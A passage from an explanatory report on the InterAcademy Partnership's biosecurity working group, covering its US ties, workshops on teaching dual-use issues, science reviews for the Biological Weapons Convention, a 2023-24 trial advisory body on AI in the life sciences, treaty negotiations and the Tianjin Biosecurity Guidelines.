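The ties to the United States involve people and governance as well as money. The chair appointed in 2020 was American, as were the two ex-officio members who served alongside the chair. Nancy Connell, the US member since 2025, worked at the US National Academies from 2021 to 2024, according to a National Academies biography. In IAP as a whole, one of the two co-presidents and the treasurer are American, and the US National Academy of Sciences has a permanent seat on the Advisory Committee because it hosts the Washington office.

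Nobody appears to have argued in print that this compromises the working group, but that is weak evidence of independence because most accounts of the group come from IAP, its members or their partners. A sceptical government could point to the BWC's Meeting of Experts in 2021, where the US representative invited the Federation of American Scientists to present to the States Parties the findings of the project on science advice, which the State Department had largely funded.

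The Tianjin guidelines are the best evidence that American money does not simply buy American positions. The State Department helped to pay for them although they began as a proposal by China and Pakistan, and the organisations developing them kept in close touch with both the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Funding IAP does not guarantee a place in the working group either. Italy provides far more of IAP's income than the United States does, but it has had no member in the group since 2025.

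As a general safeguard, IAP's 2021 statutes require the Board to carry out due diligence before it accepts a contribution that might create a conflict of interest. Both of the State Department's projects were under way before the academies endorsed that rule.

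## How the work moved from codes of conduct to science advice and AI

The surveys of 2006 and 2007 showed that few academies had acted on the 2005 statement. The working group then put more of its effort into teaching scientists about misuse and explaining new science to diplomats. It also kept working on codes of conduct, and the kinds of work overlapped. Its first science review took place in 2006, before the second survey, and its most ambitious project on codes produced a text only in 2021.

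### Teaching scientists about misuse

In spring 2008 the Hungarian Academy of Sciences hosted the second International Forum on Biosecurity in Budapest. It gave more attention to education than the first forum in Como, where participants had spent much of their time on IAP's draft statement. That August the BWC's Meeting of Experts discussed education, oversight and codes of conduct together. IAP used the meeting's papers to draw up points for its members. Three of those listed in the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Biosecurity initiatives 2005-2016* repeat the 2005 statement almost word for word. The principles had not changed, but scientists could hardly follow them without having heard of the BWC.

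The Warsaw workshop of November 2009 aimed to close that gap. Participants surveyed existing teaching materials and discussed how to fit dual-use issues into scientists' training. The workshop's report concluded that every life scientist should receive an introduction to the subject, normally within courses on biosafety, bioethics or responsible research. It recommended an open-access collection of teaching materials, networks of trained teachers, and methods for assessing whether the teaching had any effect. Using existing courses meant that a university would not need to find room in the timetable or hire a weapons specialist, but a lecturer short of time can easily reduce the topic to a slide or two.

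The US National Academies followed up with institutes for university teachers, first in Aqaba, Jordan, in September 2012 and later in Asia. Instead of lecturing, teachers practised having students work through cases and debate them. In 2016 IAP and The World Academy of Sciences joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in planning a workshop in Pretoria on responsible research in chemistry and biology.

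IAP's more recent outreach has been lighter. It agreed to publicise and help judge a contest for young professionals run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (InterAcademy Partnership, *IAP Joins as Co-Sponsor of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition*, 2025). The prize included presenting the winning paper at a BWC side event.

### Reviewing science for the treaty

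At each Review Conference, the States Parties are supposed to take account of new scientific developments. Few diplomats can judge what a new laboratory technique means for biological weapons, so the working group gathered scientists before the conference and sent their findings to Geneva.

The Beijing workshop of November 2010 shows how this worked. An international committee turned the discussions into a report organised around three themes:

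- Research in the life sciences was moving very fast.
- The capacity to do it was spreading to more countries, and beyond traditional research institutions.
- Fields outside biology, such as engineering and computing, were contributing more and more.

The committee judged that none of the trends it had examined fell outside the treaty's ban. This mattered because a technique that escaped the ban would have required governments to reinterpret or amend the treaty. The Implementation Support Unit included a summary of the report in its official background paper for the 2011 Review Conference, so the findings reached every delegation through the treaty's own channels. This would probably have been harder if the committee had made policy recommendations, since some governments would have objected to them. The committee made none, so the delegations had to decide what, if anything, to do about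 the three trends.

The London workshop of September 2006 had used much the same method. Scientists discussed subjects including immunology, drug delivery and RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. The organisers wrote a report for that year's Review Conference and held a seminar in Geneva on the conference's second day. Scientists, officials and security experts from 30 countries attended the Warsaw review in September 2015, according to the IAP Biosecurity Working Group. The consultancy Biosecure drafted the report, and the academies published it that December, well before the 2016 conference. It included a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily a consensus of the participants or of IAP's member academies.

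The group also held smaller workshops in Geneva shortly before the BWC's summer meetings. One in August 2014, on how germs cause disease, drew about 30 people. A year later, about 40 attended another on microbes that produce medicines and biofuels.

The method's weakness is its timing. Biologists turned the CRISPR system into a tool for editing genes in 2012, just after one Review Conference and four years before the next. IAP and three partners did not hold their workshop on the security implications of genome editing until October 2017. IAP reported that Robin Fears of EASAC presented an overview of it in Geneva that December, by invitation, at a meeting held just before the States Parties met. This got the findings to Geneva quickly, but it depended on academies having chosen the subject, found the money and received an invitation.

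### Why the BWC has no scientific advisers of its own

The Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation, the OPCW, has a scientific advisory board. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the board's 25 members serve rotating terms in a personal capacity. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created no comparable organisation, and the protocol talks that might have led to one collapsed in 2001. Governments with many scientists can get advice at home. An expert group of the International Science Council (2025) argued that a dedicated body would give timely information to all States Parties, whatever their scientific resources.

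The working group took up the question in April 2016, when the British, Polish and American academies held a roundtable on IAP's behalf during preparations for that year's Review Conference. People from 13 countries attended. The InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* records that they discussed when in the treaty's five-year cycle advice should come, where the advisers should meet, and how the models then under discussion handled these questions. The 2016 conference created no advisory body.

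At the next conference, in 2022, the States Parties decided to develop a mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation and assistance, and set up a negotiating group to work out the details. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows that the cooperation mechanism also depends on that group's recommendations. Pairing the two makes agreement harder, because states that mainly want help with peaceful biology have a reason to withhold agreement on scientific advice until they get that help, and states that mainly want the advice have a reason to do the same with cooperation.

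### The trial run of 2023 and 2024

While governments negotiated, IAP and the US National Academies ran a "proof of concept" exercise in which a simulated advisory body discussed AI in the life sciences. The exercise tested the "hybrid" model that the States Parties were considering, in which a large group open to experts from every State Party discusses a topic and a smaller group then examines it in depth.

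The large group met online on 14 November 2023, in two sessions with identical agendas so that people in different time zones could attend. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The smaller group met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries. (IAP's account of the procedure gives 26 to 28 February in the text but 27 and 28 on the cover.)

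The organisers chose participants for their expertise and balanced the group by region, sex and career stage. In Trieste the name tags showed no countries, to remind participants that they spoke for themselves. Peter McGrath of IAP chaired, and a participant acting as science adviser drafted the report overnight. The organisers thought a permanent body would need about a month to do the same.

In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024), the organisers concluded that a hybrid body was feasible and that both halves were useful, since the open meeting narrowed a broad subject and the smaller one could then go into detail. They denied that the hybrid was merely a political compromise. They also advised the States Parties to set clear rules for choosing members and topics, and to balance openness with confidentiality.

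The exercise shows that scientists from 32 countries can discuss a sensitive subject for two days and agree on a record of what they said. It is weaker evidence that an official body would work. The organisers judged their own exercise. They set out to learn, among other things, how such a body would choose its topics, but they picked AI themselves. States Parties could suggest experts, but the organisers decided whom to invite, so they never had to accept an unsuitable nominee or lose a suitable one to a government's objection. The participants also did not try to agree on recommendations, which an official body would probably find hardest to settle.

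IAP presented the findings in Geneva on 11 December 2024, during a session of the negotiating group. IAP's news item about the event, *BWC*, reports that 26 people attended in person and more than 50 online.

### Where the negotiations stand

By late August 2026 the negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events. The draft provides for a Review Group, a Reporting Committee and temporary working groups on particular subjects. The Review Group would report to the States Parties every year, and each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Experts would serve as individuals.

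The percentage may overstate how close the talks are to success. Every agreed paragraph is provisional until the States Parties accept the whole text by consensus, so one country can block it. In August they still disagreed about the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting and restrictions on trade. On the advisory mechanism, only the United States declined to join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the experts. Delegations also had not settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions.

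The negotiating group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the group succeeds, its report goes to the 2027 Review Conference, which could set up the advisory body. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned delegates that they might need to arrange for that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, or they could have to wait for the 2032 conference. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but said that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

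### What the experts in Trieste said about AI

*Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the technical report of the Trieste meeting, is one of two AI papers that the InterAcademy Partnership lists on the working group's project page. The meeting's participants were most concerned about protein design, because software that designs proteins as medicines might also design toxins or infectious proteins such as prions. They thought this was immediately relevant to the BWC and suggested that a temporary group of specialists examine it.

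They also pointed out that AI produces designs, and that turning a design into a biological agent still requires a laboratory, equipment and skill. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some participants worried that attention to AI could distract governments from older biological threats, which may offer an easier route to a weapon.

AI could help screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early, and summarise the declarations that States Parties exchange about their biological activities. Participants disagreed about its effect on poorer countries. Some expected AI to narrow the gap with rich countries by making information easier to share and analyse, while others expected it to widen the gap because the tools require money and expertise. The report explains that these views conflicted because the hopeful discussion had left out those requirements.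 The pessimists' argument was therefore more complete, although cheaper tools could weaken it.

A bomb or missile part is fairly easy to recognise as part of a weapon, but AI is a general tool, and using it in research makes the researcher's intentions harder to judge. The BWC already had this problem with laboratories, because whether it permits an activity depends on the activity's purpose. Participants thought AI might help to spot suspicious purchases or publications, but doubted that such monitoring could establish intent, and warned that it could harm privacy.

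Parts of the report soon became outdated. In early 2024 the participants noted that protein design tools did not extend to systems as complex as viruses. When Meyer opened the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports of AI designing viruses never seen in nature. The participants had expected some of the limits to loosen, and this change supports their request for continuous review of AI in biology.

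The working group did not write the Trieste report. IAP and the US National Academies ran the meeting, and their account of the procedure mentions the group only as one source of experts. But Kavita Berger, an ex-officio member of the group, was a vice-chair and led one of the main discussions.

The other paper is *The Double-Edged Helix: DNA, Artificial Intelligence and the Biosecurity Challenge*. It is probably more recent than the Trieste report, because IAP places it higher in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest. Being on the list doesn't show that the group wrote it, since the list also includes the World Health Organization's guidance on responsible use of the life sciences. AI is therefore a recent interest of IAP's in which members of the group have taken part, but calling it an established programme of the group would be an exaggeration.

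### The Tianjin guidelines

Codes of conduct returned to prominence with the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and IAP worked with scientists from about 20 countries to develop them from the earlier proposal by China and Pakistan. IAP endorsed the guidelines in July 2021, and they are available in all six official UN languages.

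Like the 2005 statement, the guidelines are voluntary principles that institutions can use to write or improve their own codes. There are ten, twice as many as in the statement, and they cover more of the research process. Scientists should consider risks at every stage of a project, and both journals and authors should weigh the benefits of publishing results against the possible harm. Other principles deal with the welfare of research subjects, public engagement and international cooperation. The greatest difference is that research institutions, funders and regulators should also monitor risks and provide training, whereas the statement was addressed mainly to individual scientists and their supervisors. In this respect the guidelines are closer to the Dutch code of 2007 than to IAP's 2005 statement.

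The States Parties have not endorsed the guidelines. They came up again in August 2026, in the draft report that also covered the advisory body. Negotiators had by then weakened the draft's wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge". CBW Events reports that the United States proposed deleting the sentence, while Iran preferred "take note". China replied that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. The United States took this position even though its State Department had helped to pay for the guidelines. Guthrie does not give a reason. It may reflect a change of policy in Washington, or a reluctance to give China a diplomatic success.

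Scientists can follow the guidelines whatever word the diplomats choose. The Global Young Academy ran a project to promote the guidelines directly to scientists. Endorsement would still help, since it would give a ministry or university a reason to act that does not depend on the enthusiasm of a few scientists.

### How much influence the work has had

There is good evidence that people in Geneva know the group's work and find it useful. The chair circulated the 2005 statement to every delegation, the Implementation Support Unit used the Beijing report, and governments are now arguing over a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines. The citations are weaker evidence. The National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) lists the 2005 statement in its references, but the US National Academies helped to found the group and would be expected to know its first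 publication.

It is much harder to show that any government changed its policy because of the group. The best example would be the advisory body, whose structure in the draft is close to the one IAP tested. But the States Parties were considering the hybrid model before the test, and IAP's organisers drew on earlier work by UNIDIR and the Federation of American Scientists. The OPCW also had temporary working groups long before the Trieste participants recommended them. At most, the exercise may have reassured some delegations that the model was practical.

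There is even less evidence from laboratories. The Dutch code is the clearest case of a national text that followed from the 2005 statement, but nobody has shown that researchers behaved differently afterwards. Workshop attendance figures show how many people heard the message. To learn whether they acted on it, somebody would have to check months later whether they had changed a course, a safety review or an experiment. The Warsaw committee recommended this kind of assessment in its report on teaching.

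Jo Husbands argued in 2020 that appeals to scientists' social responsibility may work better than appeals to security alone. Some respondents to IAP's second survey had reported little concern about biological weapons in most African countries, which gives her argument some support. A scientist who thinks an attack unlikely may still accept a duty to consider how others could use a discovery, particularly if it comes with familiar duties to patients, colleagues and the environment. The Warsaw committee's advice to teach dual-use issues within ethics and safety courses follows the same logic, as does the breadth of the Tianjin guidelines.

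The drawback of this approach is that scientists can agree they should be responsible without ever thinking about weapons. A fair test would try each kind of appeal on similar groups of scientists and compare what they did afterwards. Without such a test, Husbands's argument remains a plausible interpretation of experience.
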